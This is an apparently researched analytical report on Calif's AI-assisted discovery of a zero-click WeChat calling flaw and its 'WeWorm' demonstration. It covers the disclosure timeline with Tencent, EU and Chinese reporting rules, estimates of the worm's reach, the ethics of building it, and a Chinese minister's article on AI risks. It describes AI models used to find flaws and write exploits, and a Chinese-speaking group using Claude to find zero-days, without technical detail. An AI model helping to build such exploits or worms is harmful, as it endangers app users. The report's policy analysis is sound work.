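Which model did the work would matter for policy. If Calif depended on a restricted model such as Mythos Preview, limits on access might have kept less careful people from repeating its work, at least for a while. If an open-weight model found the flaw and wrote the exploits, such limits would have made little difference, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. Calif's answer does not say which model did which part of the work, so either case is possible.

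## 24 July to 4 September 2026: the report to Tencent and the fix

Calif reported the flaw to Tencent the day after its own engineers learned of it. Five weeks later, Calif confirmed that Tencent had blocked the attack for all users. Nearly all the dates come from the timeline in Calif's write-up. Tencent has not published a timeline, but Kiến Thức reports that the date of the app updates matches Tencent's release log.

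| Date | Event | Days after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Calif reports the flaw to Tencent | 0 |
| 25–28 July | Ban on Calif's WeChat accounts | 1–4 |
| 21 August | Tencent releases WeChat 8.0.77 for Android and 8.0.76 for the iPhone | 28 |
| 26 August | Tencent tells Calif that it is assessing the issue | 33 |
| 28 August | Calif confirms that Tencent's servers block its exploit for all users | 35 |
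| 3 September | Calif gives Tencent its technical analysis and working exploits | 41 |
| 4 September | Tencent confirms that an attacker could use the flaw to run commands remotely | 42 |
| 8 September | Calif publishes | 46 |

Calif does not explain the ban on its test accounts, which began the day after its report. An automatic system may have reacted to unusual activity, or someone at Tencent may have shut the accounts on purpose. Calif had its accounts back on 29 July and later thanked Tencent for "a successful collaboration".

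The late August dates look out of order because Tencent released the updates five days before it told Calif that it was assessing the issue. Tencent's engineers may have been further along than the people writing to Calif knew. "Assessing" may also have meant judging how serious the flaw was, which Tencent did not settle until 4 September.

### What the order shows

Tencent had protected its users before it received the exploits, so the July report must have contained enough for its engineers to work with, although Calif has not said what was in it. The exploits helped settle how serious the flaw was, because Tencent confirmed the danger of remote commands a day after receiving them.

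The worm is harder to justify as a contribution to the repair. Calif finished it on 11 August, ten days before the app updates and 17 days before Calif confirmed the server-side block. During that time, Calif had a working worm for a flaw in the current version of an app with more than 1.4 billion monthly users. Calif warns that "one lab accident" could release something like WeWorm. It has shown that it used its own test phones, but has not otherwise described its precautions in any detail.

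However, Calif could only demonstrate the worm on the live service before Tencent's servers blocked the exploit for everyone. Whether the warning to the public was worth the risk of building the worm while the flaw was open is a matter of judgement, but Tencent did not need the worm to protect its users.

Tencent responded fairly quickly by its own past standards. An older WeChat flaw was made public about five months after the Zero Day Initiative reported it in September 2020. Cisco Talos' *Vulnerability in Tencent WeChat custom browser could lead to remote code execution* describes a 2024 case in which Tencent took about a month to acknowledge a flaw and another two weeks to ship a new version. Exploiting that flaw required the victim to click a link, but attackers were already using it.

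Tencent took 28 days from the report to release its updates, nine days longer than Calif's engineers took to get from learning of the flaw to a polished worm. An attacker who had found the same flaw in July and worked as fast as Calif would have had more than a week to use a worm. The server-side block may have shortened that period, because Calif confirmed the block on 28 August but Tencent could have switched it on earlier.

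### What Tencent said

Tencent made its fullest public statement to the news agency AFP on 9 September, the day after Calif published. It said it had "no evidence" of any attack. According to The Standard's copy of the AFP report, Tencent also called Calif's finding a "potential security issue", said that the fix on its servers required "no app update or any other action" from users, and thanked the researchers. A spokeswoman had already told The New York Times much the same, according to TNW.

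What Tencent said about the block is well supported, since Calif had tested it with its own exploit.

"No evidence" of an attack is a much weaker claim. It means that Tencent knew of none when it made the statement. Tencent hasn't explained what records it keeps, whether an attack would have left a trace in them, or how far back it searched, so it is hard to judge how reassuring the statement is. Tencent had also had the working exploits for only six days, and in any earlier search it would have known less about what to look for. Neither company has said how long the flaw had been in WeChat. If it had been there for years, a search of recent records could miss an old attack.

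Paganini (2026), in *WeChat Worm Can Hijack Accounts Without Victims Answering Calls*, points out that without technical details, defenders have no clear signs to search for and users cannot tell whether they were ever targeted with a call. Paganini also writes that "researchers" found no evidence of real attacks, which makes it sound as if Calif ran a second, independent search. Calif's write-up does not mention one, and Calif would not normally have access to Tencent's records.

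Still, probably nobody attacked WeChat users this way on a large scale, because a worm that took over accounts and called their owners' friends would have been hard to miss. Quiet use against a few chosen people is much harder to rule out, and governments have mostly used zero-click attacks that way.

### What is missing from the public record

By about 10 September, reporters had found no advisory from Tencent. The latest notice on its security response site dated from April 2022, and the release notes for the August updates mentioned only bug fixes. There was also no CVE, and no statement about the HarmonyOS, Windows, Mac and Linux versions of WeChat.

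It was also unclear whether Tencent had removed the flaw or only blocked Calif's exploit. This is the most important unknown for safety, because blocking one exploit may not stop another that uses the same flaw. Calif's timeline says the app updates "mitigated the bug", but that Tencent had mitigated "our exploit" on the server side. If Calif chose those words carefully, the new versions fix the flaw to some extent, and the servers protect users of older versions from that exploit.

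The order of events also suggests that the block was not narrow. Tencent put it in place before it had Calif's exploits, so it probably designed the block around the flaw described in the July report. However, Calif ran its tests on Tencent's service, and Tencent may have learned from watching them. "Mitigated" is also a weaker word than "fixed", and Calif has declined to clarify it. Several news outlets, including Semafor, reported that Tencent fixed the issue.

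The server-side block requires no action from users, but Kiến Thức adds that running the latest version is still safer.

Some of these gaps may have closed by December. A flaw can receive a CVE months after the vendor fixes it, and Calif has promised to present its full analysis at a conference. Calif also says it will share the technical details once its work with app developers on similar weaknesses is further along, but it has given no date for the presentation or the details.

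### What European law would require

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security duties for companies that supply software or connected devices in the EU. It covers free apps if their makers earn money from them in other ways, such as by selling services through the app. If a mobile app needs its maker's servers to work, those servers count as part of the product. The Act therefore almost certainly covers WeChat as Tencent offers it in Europe, including the servers that carry the fix. It would cover Weixin, the mainland Chinese version, only if Tencent also supplied that version in the EU.

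The first duties began on 11 September 2026, three days after Calif published. A maker must now report any "actively exploited vulnerability" to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. It must also inform affected users. These duties extend to products already on the market, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

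Tencent would not have had to report WeWorm even if this had happened a month later. Under the Act, a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it on a system without the owner's permission. Calif was not malicious and attacked its own phones. A separate duty covers severe security incidents, but a researcher's test like this probably does not qualify.

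Tencent's "no evidence" statement therefore has some legal weight. If the company discovered today that someone had used the flaw, the 24-hour period would probably start, since it runs from when the maker becomes aware. Tying the period to awareness also weakens the rule, because a company that searches its records less thoroughly is less likely to find anything it must report.

From 11 December 2027, once a security update is available, the Act will require the maker to publish a description of the flaw, the products affected, the flaw's impact and severity, and what users can do about it. These details would fill most of the gaps in the WeChat record. A release note that mentions only bug fixes would not meet the requirement. In justified cases, the maker may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the patch. The required details do not include a CVE number, although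 the Act provides for ENISA to add certain reported flaws to a European database with the maker's agreement.

This duty is less certain to cover a case exactly like WeChat's, because it applies once a "security update" is available and the European Union text does not define that term. Tencent's August app releases look like security updates. But Tencent describes its remedy as a server change that needed no update, and a company that made only such a change might argue that it had nothing to publish.

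TNW's summary of the law leaves out an exception for older products. A product placed on the market before 11 December 2027 comes under the wider duties only if its maker substantially modifies it after that date. WeChat dates from 2011. An app that keeps gaining new functions will probably be substantially modified at some point, but a bug fix alone might not count.

### What Chinese law would require

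China's rules on security vulnerabilities would probably have required Tencent to report the flaw to the government, but not to the public, within two days. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry issued the rules on 12 July 2021, and they took effect that September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). Digital Policy Alert's database of technology laws lists them as still in force (*Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*).

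*Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), by two lawyers at a Chinese firm, sets out what a company must do when it learns of a flaw in its product. The company must verify the flaw immediately, repair it in good time and report it to the industry ministry's platform within two days. Unlike the European duty, this one applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw. If Tencent's two days began with Calif's report, they ended on 26 July, almost four weeks before the app updates. Tencent's public statements do not mention reporting the flaw to the ministry, but such reports are not normally public.

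The duty to tell users is narrower. A company must inform them of the flaw and the remedy if they need to do something themselves, such as upgrade their software. Tencent says its users did not need to do anything, so the lack of an advisory may well be lawful in China. The fines range from 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, which is small for a company of Tencent's size, and apply only if the company refuses to correct a breach or the breach has serious consequences.

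Researchers face much tighter limits in China than Calif did in California. They may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless they go through the authorities. They may not release tools for exploiting it, deliberately exaggerate its dangers, or give undisclosed information about it to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* describes the rules as governing disclosure inside China, so they probably did not bind Calif. A Chinese company could have been in trouble for letting an American newspaper follow its work and briefing the White House before publishing, as Calif did.

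#### Who sees the reports

The rules do not openly require companies to give flaws to the intelligence services. But *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concludes that they give the government, and subsequently the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, access to flaws that earlier rules had missed (quoted in Duo's *How security flaws became a national resource in China*). According to an interview about the report with The World (2024), companies report flaws to an intermediate body whose members include the military and the intelligence services. The interviewee compares this to making American companies report flaws to the country's civilian cybersecurity agency, then telling the CIA and the National Security Agency to work with it on the database.

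If Tencent filed on time and the system works as Cary and Del Rosso describe, the Ministry of State Security could have known about the WeChat flaw in late July, well before Tencent had protected its users and more than six weeks before the ministry's head published his warning about AI. No public evidence shows that the ministry knew about the flaw or used it.

Critics objected to the two-day rule from the start. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs an American policy think tank, told The Record that it was "the most troubling part of the law". Katie Moussouris, who helped establish the practice of paying researchers for reporting flaws, was more worried that other countries would copy the rule. She argued that when a government collects unpatched flaws, its adversaries can steal them.

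Her objection also applies to some extent to the European Union's system, which requires companies to report exploited flaws within 24 hours, often before a patch exists. But attackers already know about those flaws, so a leaked report would do less harm. The rules also call for strict security protocols for flaws that have no remedy, and let the authorities delay passing on sensitive reports. China's rule covers flaws that only the finder and the maker know about, as seems to have been true of WeChat's in July.

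Calif did not give Tencent its working exploits until 3 September, after the block was in place, and has not said why. Because of the delay, the Chinese government could not have got a working exploit from Calif's report while WeChat users were still exposed, even if Tencent passed on everything it received within two days.

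## 8 September 2026: the publication, the estimates of harm and the objections

Calif published its write-up on Tuesday 8 September, alongside the New York Times article. The newspaper opened with an imagined attack in which an old friend calls, you don't pick up, and "within hours, millions of people have suffered the same fate". OODA Loop's *A.I. Models Built a Computer Worm That Could Rapidly Hack WeChat Accounts* reproduces the passage.

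In August more than 100 organisations, including Calif, signed an open letter warning of a coming wave of AI-driven attacks. Days later, according to TNW, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven attacks were the most immediate threat to that system. Calif therefore had a receptive audience, and much of the coverage focused on how many people its worm could have reached.

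### Millions, hundreds of millions or a billion

The lowest estimate comes from the press. Help Net Security wrote that the worm could reach millions of devices within hours, and TechRadar also used "millions" in a headline, *Experts build WeChat worm able to spread across millions* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Help Net Security gives no basis for its number, which may repeat the opening scene of the New York Times article.

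Vinh Nguyen, the former National Security Agency data scientist who reviewed the work, gave a much higher estimate. "Within hours, you could reach hundreds of millions of devices," he told the newspaper. He also called it one of the most troubling attacks he had seen.

Calif gave the highest figure, "over a billion phones (or accounts)", but did not say how long a worm might take to reach them. The figure appears to be WeChat's user count, rounded down, and eSecurity Planet rightly calls it a theoretical estimate, not a confirmed count of vulnerable devices.

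Other outlets repeated the estimates without attributing them. 世界新聞網's *加州Calif AI電腦蠕蟲 能快速駭入微信 騰訊回應了*, a Chinese-language summary of the New York Times report, states that the worm can break into WeChat accounts on hundreds of millions of devices within hours, without naming Nguyen. In the next paragraph, it says millions of accounts. A reader could mistake both figures for test results.

Neither Nguyen nor Calif has published a calculation to support their estimates. Calif's figure would require a worm to take over more than two thirds of WeChat's 1.439 billion monthly active accounts. Nguyen's would require it to take over at least one account in seven within hours.

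### What the published facts support

Calif's demonstration involved three phones and two takeovers. It is good evidence that an account taken over in this way could be used to attack the next one, on both Android and the iPhone, but very weak evidence about what would happen across hundreds of millions of accounts. Calif has not published how often its exploit failed, and its known tests covered only one release of WeChat for each system. The billion also includes people who use WeChat on HarmonyOS, for which no test results are public.

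The caller also had to be on the victim's friend list, so the worm could not call just anyone. Calif thinks this would have been a minor obstacle. It may be right, but nobody has published evidence of how much the requirement would have slowed a real outbreak.

Tencent's central control of the service is a better reason to doubt the largest estimates. The company eventually blocked the exploit on its own servers, which protected every user at once without an app update. Any estimate of what a worm could do "within hours" therefore depends on what Tencent would have done in those hours. Tencent took about five weeks to protect its users after Calif's private report. A visible outbreak would have given it much stronger reasons to hurry, and it might have taken drastic measures such as suspending calls, but its engineers would have had to start without a report explaining the flaw. Tencent has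 not said how fast it could have reacted.

The number of accounts reached is also a poor measure of harm. WeChat Pay has its own checks, so an attacker who takes over an account can't necessarily take the user's money. Reading people's private messages and impersonating them to their friends would still be serious, and Calif demonstrated that kind of access.

Millions of accounts seems a believable estimate for an attack that caught Tencent unprepared. Hundreds of millions is possible, but that estimate rests on one experienced person's judgement. The figure of a billion seems to refer to the number of people who use the app.

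### Three earlier worms

Worms that really did spread give some sense of scale.

| Worm | Reach | Speed | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer, January 2003 | At least 75,000 computers | Over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes | Network operators blocked its traffic, and owners restarted and patched their machines |
| Samy, October 2005 | More than a million MySpace profiles | About 20 hours | MySpace took its site offline to remove it |
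| WannaCry, May 2017 | More than 300,000 computers in 150 countries | Most of them within days | A researcher activated an off switch in its code on the first day, and owners installed patches |

SQL Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software. David Moore, Vern Paxson and other network researchers found that in its first minute the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Spreading "within hours" is therefore conceivable for a worm that needs no action from its victims. But Slammer ran out of targets at around 75,000 machines. WeChat has nearly 20,000 times as many monthly users, which is the main reason people like Nguyen find a worm there alarming.

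Samy is the closest parallel because it spread inside one company's social network. Samy Kamkar, then 19, put code in his MySpace profile that copied itself to the profile of anyone who viewed it, sent him a friend request from that person and added a line calling him their hero. MySpace could end the outbreak by itself because it ran the whole service, but by then the worm had reached over a million profiles. This gives some support to the press estimate of millions for WeWorm. It also shows that a company with central control may need most of a day to stop a worm, though MySpace in 2005 was a much younger business than Tencent is now.

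WannaCry reached fewer victims than Samy but did far more damage. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped it by luck when he registered a web address he had found in its code. He didn't know at first that the worm would stop spreading once that address became active.

Slammer and WannaCry spread because thousands of separate owners had not installed patches that had been available for about six months and two months respectively. In early August 2026, by contrast, no fix was available for WeChat, but one company could protect everyone once it had one. Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* (2026) explains that traditional worms exploit a single flaw, so patching it stops the spread. WeWorm was traditional in this sense, unlike the University of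 Toronto prototype that the article was about, which looked for different flaws as it spread.

None of these worms came near hundreds of millions of victims, and neither did Conficker, one of the largest worms on record, which infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. If Nguyen's estimate is right, a WeChat worm would be by far the biggest in history. The lack of a precedent does not disprove his estimate, because there has rarely been a single target as large as WeChat.

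### Who has checked Calif's claims

Nguyen is the only named outsider known to have reviewed the research. Public accounts do not say whether he read the code, ran the exploit himself or watched Calif run it, which would be very different checks. Other engineers can't learn what he saw from his praise or alarm. The New York Times followed the work for some time, which makes an outright hoax even less likely but does not amount to a technical audit.

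Tencent's confirmation is stronger evidence in one respect, because the company had every reason to dispute a false claim about its own product. Its spokeswoman confirmed the flaw to the newspaper. According to Calif's timeline, Tencent also confirmed on 4 September that an attacker could use the flaw to run commands remotely. In its own statement in The Standard, Tencent referred only to a "potential security issue". Calif's entry is probably accurate, because the firm would have taken a considerable risk by misreporting Tencent's view while publicly thanking the company.

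Neither company's confirmation covers the estimates of the worm's spread. Tencent has not said that it reproduced the worm, as opposed to the exploit, or that it agrees with any of the estimates.

Calif has published videos but no technical analysis. It plans to present one at a conference, which should let engineers judge its explanation of the flaw. If Tencent's block still works, they will not be able to repeat the demonstration on the live service, so the main evidence that the worm spread from phone to phone will still be Calif's videos and the accounts of the few people who saw the work at the time.

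### Whether Calif needed to build a worm

Calif says it acted mainly to raise public awareness that AI is giving less skilled people abilities that once belonged to well-funded organisations, and hoping to set an example of cooperation between the United States and China. According to 世界新聞網, Calif also said it built the tool to improve protection, not to sell it.

The first objection to building the worm is that Tencent did not need it to protect its users. Calif did not need it to show the danger either, because it had exploits for both Android and the iPhone by 2 August. An engineer who knew that a call could take over an account, and that the account could then make calls, would hardly have needed a demonstration on a third phone to see that the attack could spread.

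Security professionals routinely judge whether a flaw is "wormable", meaning that an attacker could build a worm around it, and they do not normally build the worm to prove it. In May 2019, for example, Microsoft warned that BlueKeep, a flaw in Windows' remote desktop service, was wormable and could lead to another WannaCry. It released patches even for versions of Windows that it no longer supported, but it did not publish a worm.

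Calif could answer that such warnings are easy to ignore. Many owners left their machines open to BlueKeep for months, and a video of phones being infected one after another is far more persuasive than the word "wormable" in a bulletin. But Tencent's block protected WeChat's users without their having to do anything, so the demonstration can only have been useful to a wider audience, such as governments and the makers of other messaging apps. Calif says it is working with app developers to reduce similar weaknesses, and the demonstration may well help with that, but the company has not yet reported any results.

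The University of Toronto researchers used a similar defence in June. Scientific American reported their view that a prototype AI worm could help the world prepare for such threats, and one expert called the research a "wake-up call". Unlike their prototype, which did not depend on one flaw in one product, Calif's worm worked against a specific app before a fix was available. The benefit of building it therefore has to be weighed against a more immediate risk.

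Calif itself warns of this risk. It includes someone taking a half-finished version in its warning about a "lab accident", and adds that WannaCry "got out that way".

That is only partly right. WannaCry relied on an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and kept secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017, and someone else used it to build the worm. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. WannaCry was therefore not a case of a laboratory losing control of its own experiment, but it is arguably the more worrying precedent for Calif, because a thief there would have found a finished worm and not just an exploit.

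Calif has not said whether it has destroyed the worm or who had access to it. Because the company warns the public about laboratory accidents, it should explain how it prevented one in its own laboratory, even if it took excellent precautions and had good reasons not to describe them.

Publication was less risky because Calif first confirmed the block and withheld the details an attacker would need. Some risk remains because the announcement revealed that WeChat's calling feature had contained a serious flaw, and neither company will say whether Tencent removed the flaw itself. That is a reason to settle that question before the promised conference talk.

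The main news reports quote no security researcher who objected to the worm on these grounds. The sharpest reaction from a named person came from Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies AI policy. According to Clubic's *Ce ver pouvait pirater votre compte WeChat pendant que votre téléphone sonnait*, Fedasiuk called the worm an extremely serious incident and said he had seen no evidence that the American government had authorised the work. He urged both countries to keep a communication channel open and to share non-sensitive information about what AI can do.

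Fedasiuk linked the episode to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The report proposes a form of deterrence in which rival powers threaten to sabotage any country's attempt to gain a decisive lead in AI. Under such deterrence, governments have to work out quickly who is behind an attack. If a worm that an American company built against China's most important app escaped, it could look like a state operation even if no government had ordered it. Clubic says Calif does this research without a mandate from any government, but Chinese officials would have had little reason to believe that in the first hours of an outbreak.

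Clubic writes that former American intelligence specialists fear an escalation in cyberspace. It names only one of them, Nguyen, and the remarks it reports from him are about the worm's severity and reach.

These concerns complicate Calif's second reason, setting an example of cooperation. Thai Duong wrote on social media that the United States and China "disagree on plenty" but should agree on keeping people safe online. Calif and Tencent did work together, despite the four-day ban on Calif's accounts, and WeChat's users benefited. But this was ordinary coordinated disclosure between two companies. Calif briefed the White House, and no public account mentions a similar briefing for Beijing. A plain report to Tencent would have set the same example, though it would have attracted much less attention.

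On balance, the exploits were easier to justify than the worm. They showed how serious the flaw was and would have supported almost everything Calif wanted to tell the public about AI. The worm made the warning more memorable, but by creating it, Calif put people at risk without asking them.

### The "wrong lesson"

Calif argues that AI favours defenders as long as they pay attention, because the flaws already exist, AI makes it possible to find and fix them quickly, and there are more good people than bad. It says "the easy reaction is to blame AI and try to curtail its further development", and calls this "the wrong lesson".

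WeWorm partly supports this. The flaw was in WeChat before Calif's AI found it, and a spyware company or an intelligence service could have found it without AI. Instead, Tencent learned of it and blocked the attack, with no known victims. 凤凰网's *美国安全公司用AI发现微信内核存在严重漏铜，通告腾讯后已修正* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news portal, cites another case of AI helping defenders, a Microsoft system of AI agents that found 16 unknown flaws in Windows' networking and authentication components, several of them serious. A broad curb on AI would also make such work harder.

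But the two parts of "find and fix" moved at very different speeds in this case. Calif says its first exploit took days, while Tencent's updates came four weeks after the report, and there is no public evidence of how much AI helped with the repair. A tool that speeds up discovery for everyone can leave people exposed for longer if repairs do not speed up as well. 凤凰网 writes that attackers and defenders are getting the same accelerator, and cites an incident, recorded by Google, in which attackers went from breaking into a company's cloud resources to stealing login details on a large scale in under six hours.

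The fact that good people outnumber bad ones also matters less than Calif suggests. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that nobody has fixed. Calif itself warns that one accident or one thief could be enough to release a worm. If so, a large majority of well-meaning researchers is not much protection, because each additional laboratory that builds worms, whatever its intentions, is another place where one could escape.

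The good outcome depended on who found the flaw first. If a criminal group with the same tools and skills had found it in July, the same speed would have worked against WeChat's users. People also hear mostly about flaws that their finders choose to report, so cases like this one tend to make AI look more useful for defence than it may be.

Calif's own statements leave it unclear how common such finds will become. Duong told The New York Times that "this bug is exceptional", while Calif's write-up describes it as one of many unusual weaknesses across messaging apps. If the flaw was a rare find, the danger to ordinary users and the case for urgent defensive work are both somewhat less general than Calif implies. Clubic adds that Calif's researchers checked every result from the AI before using it in the exploit. This is another reason to doubt that an unskilled attacker could have done the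 same in the summer of 2026, though it is weak evidence about later models.

Calif's argument is also aimed at the bluntest available policy, a halt to AI development. Governments and AI companies have less drastic options, including testing models for dangerous abilities before release, restricting access to the strongest ones, and monitoring how customers use them. The leading companies evidently accepted some restraint. Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos Preview in April. According to eSecurity Planet, OpenAI had slowed the training of its most advanced models as its Astra model approached a critical cybersecurity threshold.

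*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, finds a preliminary case that AI companies should test whether their models can help build worms, and consider safeguards if they can. The report describes all its estimates as highly uncertain because the evidence was fragmentary and the sample of experts was small. The experts also disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most. Calif may be right that stopping AI development would be a poor response to WeWorm, but its argument is not a reason to skip those tests.

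## September 2026: the Chinese intelligence chief's warning and the talks with Washington

On Sunday 13 September 2026, five days after Calif announced WeWorm, China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, published a long article about AI and national security. He named two American AI models as a threat to China. Calif, an American company, had just used AI to break into WeChat accounts, but no published evidence shows that the article was a reply, and most of it concerns other dangers. On 24 September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents.

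### Chen and his article

Chen is minister of state security and secretary of the ministry's Communist Party committee, according to Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026). Martin adds that the ministry reports to the Party's top political-legal body. In the earlier *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, Chen reviewed ten years of Xi's national security policy, counted Hong Kong's 2020 security law among its achievements, and called for more technological self-reliance and better ways to counter foreign sanctions.

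The new article appeared in 中国网信, the journal of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The journal posted it on its official account that Sunday, as the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*. The account is on WeChat, the app that Calif's worm had targeted.

In the article, Chen wants China to develop AI quickly and keep control of it. He opens with eight points from Xi's statements on AI. In the English translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he calls AI a strategic industry and treats innovation as the main driving force, with security as the baseline.

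世界新聞網 calls the article Beijing's highest-level and most detailed statement so far on the security risks of AI. It may well be the most detailed, but "highest-level" is doubtful because Xi himself had mentioned loss of control over technology as a risk in a July speech, according to an expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026).

### The six risks

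JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reproduces Chen's list. In his order, the risks are:

1. Political security. Chen wrote that hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-generated text and images, and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and in bulk. He noted how widely China now uses AI, with more than 500 million users by June 2026 and over 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) a day.
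2. Cyberattacks, which he said AI was making faster, cheaper and easier.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect data and profile people, and some Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products. Chen also criticised open-source agent tools, such as one nicknamed "Lobster" that became popular in early 2026, because outsiders could take control of a user's device or obtain private data.
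4. Monopoly. Without naming the United States, he accused "relevant countries" of using national security as a pretext for blacklists, technology controls and closed-source products.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can amplify prejudice, nobody is clearly responsible for automated decisions, and the law cannot keep up.
6. War. Chen's example was the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he said AI had gone from a supporting role to a key one.

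None of Chen's six risks is an AI system escaping human control. The Los Angeles Times described the article as a warning that "runaway AI capabilities" could threaten Communist Party rule, but Chen's first risk is people using AI against the Party. 世界新聞網 more accurately reported that American warnings tend to be about AI getting out of control, while Chen was more worried about foreign powers using it as a tool. The two governments could therefore both call AI dangerous before their talks but have different dangers in mind.

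### The passage on cyberattacks

Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of what Martin translates as a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen wrote that AI was making it quicker to find flaws and write malicious software, and that cybersecurity was entering a phase of "vulnerability industrialization, fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI".

He added that some countries and organisations could now find flaws quickly and in bulk, automatically link them into a route of attack, and complete complex hacking tasks. This, he said, greatly reduced the skill and money an attacker needed and posed a serious risk to China's critical information infrastructure. Chen did not say which countries he meant, though his two examples leave little doubt about the main one. Martin points out that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

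Some of this fits the evidence on Mythos Preview, and "industrialization" fairly describes running a model repeatedly to look for flaws. But "fully automated" goes beyond the public evidence, since even WeWorm needed close expert supervision.

Chen gave no figures for the fall in cost or required skill, and public evidence supports his claim no better than Calif's similar warning about less skilled attackers.

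The Five Eyes agencies had issued a similar warning in June without naming any models. Chen named two, both American.

Part of the reason may be that Chinese companies could not use Mythos to check their own software. In June, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, said China risked "one-way transparency" if Americans could examine important software with such models while Chinese companies had nothing comparable, according to HotNews.ro's *China anunță că are un model AI*, a Romanian account of a Reuters report. That month, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of a less powerful version of Mythos.

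People in Beijing can therefore see limits on access as an American military advantage, even when people in California see them as a safety measure. This closely links Chen's complaints about cyberattacks and monopoly.

They also conflict, because he warned that AI lowers the barrier for attackers but objected to closed-source products, and attackers can download open-weight models too. Chinese labs have become major proponents of such models. Martin says analysts see this partly as an effort to spread Chinese technology and influence standards abroad.

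### Whether the worm prompted the article

Chen did not mention WeChat, Tencent or Calif when he listed the six risks. Lianhe Zaobao, Martin and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) cover both the risks and his proposals, and none reports that he referred to the worm.

The content suggests that Chen did not need the worm to prompt his article. The latest date in his list is June 2026, before Calif found the flaw. A minister's signed article in an official journal probably also takes longer than five days to write and approve. His ministry had been warning about AI for years. In November 2023 it published an article that listed data theft, cyberattacks, and economic and military risks, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

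The planned meeting between Trump and Xi is at least as good an explanation for the timing. 世界新聞網 reported that Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told The New York Times that Chen was in effect drawing a red line before the talks.

None of this rules out some influence. The ministry may already have known about the flaw through China's reporting rules. WeWorm would have been an obvious example for Chen's argument, since it was an AI-assisted attack by an American company on an app that most of China uses. He may have left it out because the text was already finished, or to avoid embarrassing Tencent and alarming its users. These are guesses, and the public evidence shows only that the two publications were close in time.

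### What Chen left out

Chen described China only as a target of AI-driven hacking. Martin notes that Chen did not address China's use of AI in its own offensive operations, which Beijing routinely denies conducting.

Western governments and companies have attributed much hacking to the Chinese state. In May 2023 the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a formal warning about Volt Typhoon, which Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) describes as an extensive web of state-sponsored break-ins. Amy McAuliffe and James Mulvenon, who wrote the paper, think historians will see the warning as the moment when the Chinese cyber threat matured.

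One recent allegation concerns Chen's own ministry. In August 2026 American officials seized two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. Prosecutors say that a group employed by a company in Nanjing used them and sold hacking services to customers including the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military. The court records list NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate among the targets, but the public evidence does not show that the group got into every network on the list, according to The Blaze's opinion column *China's hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026).

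There is also evidence of Chinese interest in AI for hacking:

- In June, 360 announced what Zhou called a "Chinese version of Mythos", a tool that looks for software flaws automatically. He described AI of this kind as a strategic national asset, useful both for protecting infrastructure and for gaining an offensive advantage.
- Recorded Future News, which publishes The Record, reported earlier in 2026 on leaked documents. They appeared to show a state-backed training platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to support them.
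- Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to search for flaws and had found several zero-days in a major security product. The group included two people whom Anthropic identified as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

Not all of these cases are evidence of government involvement. Martin, describing the Anthropic report, does not say that the students worked for the state, and 360 is a private company promoting a product. But Zhou, unlike Chen, said openly that China wants the same abilities for attack as well as defence.

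Chen's article covers only attacks on China, so it is a poor guide to the overall balance of hacking between the two countries. The omission is unsurprising from an intelligence chief. The United States has its own history of offensive hacking, and the National Security Agency developed the exploit later used in WannaCry.

### The remedies

Chen proposed seven responses, which the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 lists in his order in *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅*. He wrote first that the Party must control the internet and data, and turn its leadership into effective governance of AI. He then called for closer coordination between government departments, so that AI security becomes part of other security work.

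His third proposal was to warn of risks better, through a platform for supervising AI security and regular guidance for companies and public bodies. Lianhe Zaobao reports that he also wanted gaps closed promptly. Of his proposals, this one bears most directly on a flaw like WeChat's, though the company that runs the app would still have to fix it.

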